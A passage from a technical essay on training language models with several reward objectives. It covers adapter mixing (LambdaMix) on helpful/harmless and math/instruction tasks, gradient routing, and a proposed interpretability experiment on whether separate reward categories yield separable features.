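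W(λ) = W₀ + c · Σ_k λ_k · B_k A_k

where W₀ is the frozen layer, B_k A_k is the adapter for objective k and c is a constant. During training, the same λ determines how strongly each adapter contributes to an answer and how much each reward counts. A user can later choose any λ without more training.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to be helpful and harmless, then tested eleven settings of λ. The range is the highest average score minus the lowest.

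| Training | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture varies, reward weights fixed | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights vary, adapter mixture fixed | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Both fixed | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Weights in the prompt, no separate adapters | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

When the rewards didn't vary with the mixture, switching between the two adapters barely changed the model's behaviour, so having two adapters was not enough to separate the objectives. Varying the adapters and rewards together gave about six times the range of putting the weights in the prompt. The advantage was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where LambdaMix had ranges of 0.79 and 0.32, compared with 0.58 and 0.30 for the method from *One Model for All*.

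The adapters still don't hold one behaviour each, because every adapter learns from every reward. An adapter's update is proportional to its own λ, and each reward counts in proportion to its λ. If the two weights always add up to 1 and the first is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the helpfulness adapter gets on average

- 1/3 from the helpfulness reward, the average of λ₁²
- 1/6 from the harmlessness reward, the average of λ₁λ₂

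Harmlessness supplies a third of the total weight in the helpfulness adapter's updates. At the start of training, when the weights are equal, it supplies half. This calculation leaves out normalisation, but it shows why deleting an adapter would not cleanly remove what one reward taught.

Removing an adapter also leaves the frozen model's abilities in place. With all the weight on helpfulness, LambdaMix explained a marketing trick but still included an ethical caveat. That answer scored higher on harmlessness than the one with equal weights (7.8 versus 5.8), though the averages over many prompts moved in the expected direction.

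In a second task, Qwen3.6-27B solved mathematics problems while following instructions about format, length or wording. Moving all the weight from instructions to mathematics raised accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3% but lowered the share of instructions followed from 97.8% to 74.5%. This is strong control over a trade-off rather than selective removal. The researchers trained two objectives together in every task, so the results don't show what happens to a third behaviour. Karouzos and Aletras did not use the QA-Feedback rewards.

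### Confining what each reward can change

Gradient routing restricts which parameters each piece of training data can change, using rules set in advance. The method, described in *Gradient Routing* (2024), multiplies gradients by masks that depend on the data. In the simplest case, a mask of 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it. A blocked part of the network still contributes to the output, but it doesn't learn from that example. The masks can differ between documents or between tokens.

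With category rewards, the update to a group of parameters p could be

Σ_k m_(k,p) · w_k · Σ_t A_t^k · ∇_p log π(a_t | s_t)

where m_(k,p) is 1 if category k may train those parameters and 0 otherwise, and A_t^k is that category's advantage for token t. One practical version would give each category its own adapter and let only that category's reward train it. A developer could then switch off the relevance adapter after training and measure what changed.

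Such a mask controls which adapter a reward changes, but not what behaviour that adapter learns. The factual adapter could learn to copy passages, in which case switching it off would also make answers less complete. The completeness adapter might learn to copy too, and some factual accuracy would then remain after the factual adapter was switched off. Each adapter would also have learned while the others were active, so removing one could make the rest work less well. A developer could reduce that risk by randomly switching adapters off during training, though this might make the full model worse.

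There seems to be no published test of gradient routing on these three rewards. Gradient routing would make removal easier to study than in an ordinary policy, because researchers would know which parts of the model each reward had changed.

### The experiment that could answer the question

A decisive test would combine category-specific training with an intervention inside the model. The researchers would start with several copies of one current open-weight model and train them in three ways:

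- on relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, with each reward's credit going to its own tokens
- on the sum of the same three rewards, given once at the end
- on a single preference score

The second version would show whether an effect comes from where credit is placed or just from using category labels. Each version would need several training runs.

The researchers would then look for each category's features by comparing pairs of answers of equal length. For relevance, one answer would contain a useful detail and the other a digression. For factual accuracy, one would have a correct name and the other a false one, and the researchers would keep associated and unassociated errors separate. Completeness is harder because missing text has no activations, so they would compare the point where an answer stops too soon with the same point in an answer that goes on to give the missing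 fact. They would need to find the features with one set of questions and test them with another, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for features.

Next, the researchers would disable one category's features by setting them to their average values from before reinforcement learning. This aims to undo what training added without destroying abilities the model already had. Disabling random features of similar size would show how much damage any intervention causes.

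People who don't know which model wrote an answer would then mark all three categories, with answer length held fixed. The effect on category j of disabling category k's features could be

E_jk = ( S_j after disabling k − S_j before ) / ( S_j before − S_j trained without reward j )

where S_j is the score for category j. A value of −1 means that the intervention removed as much as leaving out the reward would have. The denominator uses a model trained without the reward because the starting model may score almost the same as the trained one, as it did for relevance in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

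The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

| Features disabled | Effect on | If features are separate | If relevance and completeness share a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Relevance | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Relevance | Completeness | 0 | +0.6 |
| Completeness | Completeness | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Completeness | Relevance | 0 | +0.6 |

The positive values reflect a feature that one reward strengthens and the other weakens, such as a tendency to copy background. Undoing one reward's effect on that feature would then help the other category. The researchers would repeat the comparison at fixed points in identical answers to confirm that changes in the text don't explain the link.

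The same measurements on the model trained with a single preference score would show whether category rewards affected how separate the features were. If the features were equally separate in both models, the separation probably came from earlier training. If they were separate only in the model trained with category rewards, that would be good evidence that those rewards caused the separation.

Most of the necessary methods already exist. Zhai and colleagues have a way to direct each reward to its own tokens, and Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate two behaviours within the same heads. But no published study seems to have combined these methods for these categories. Wu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and *Bone Soups* all trained policies on the QA-Feedback rewards and compared the policies' answers without examining the features that produced them.
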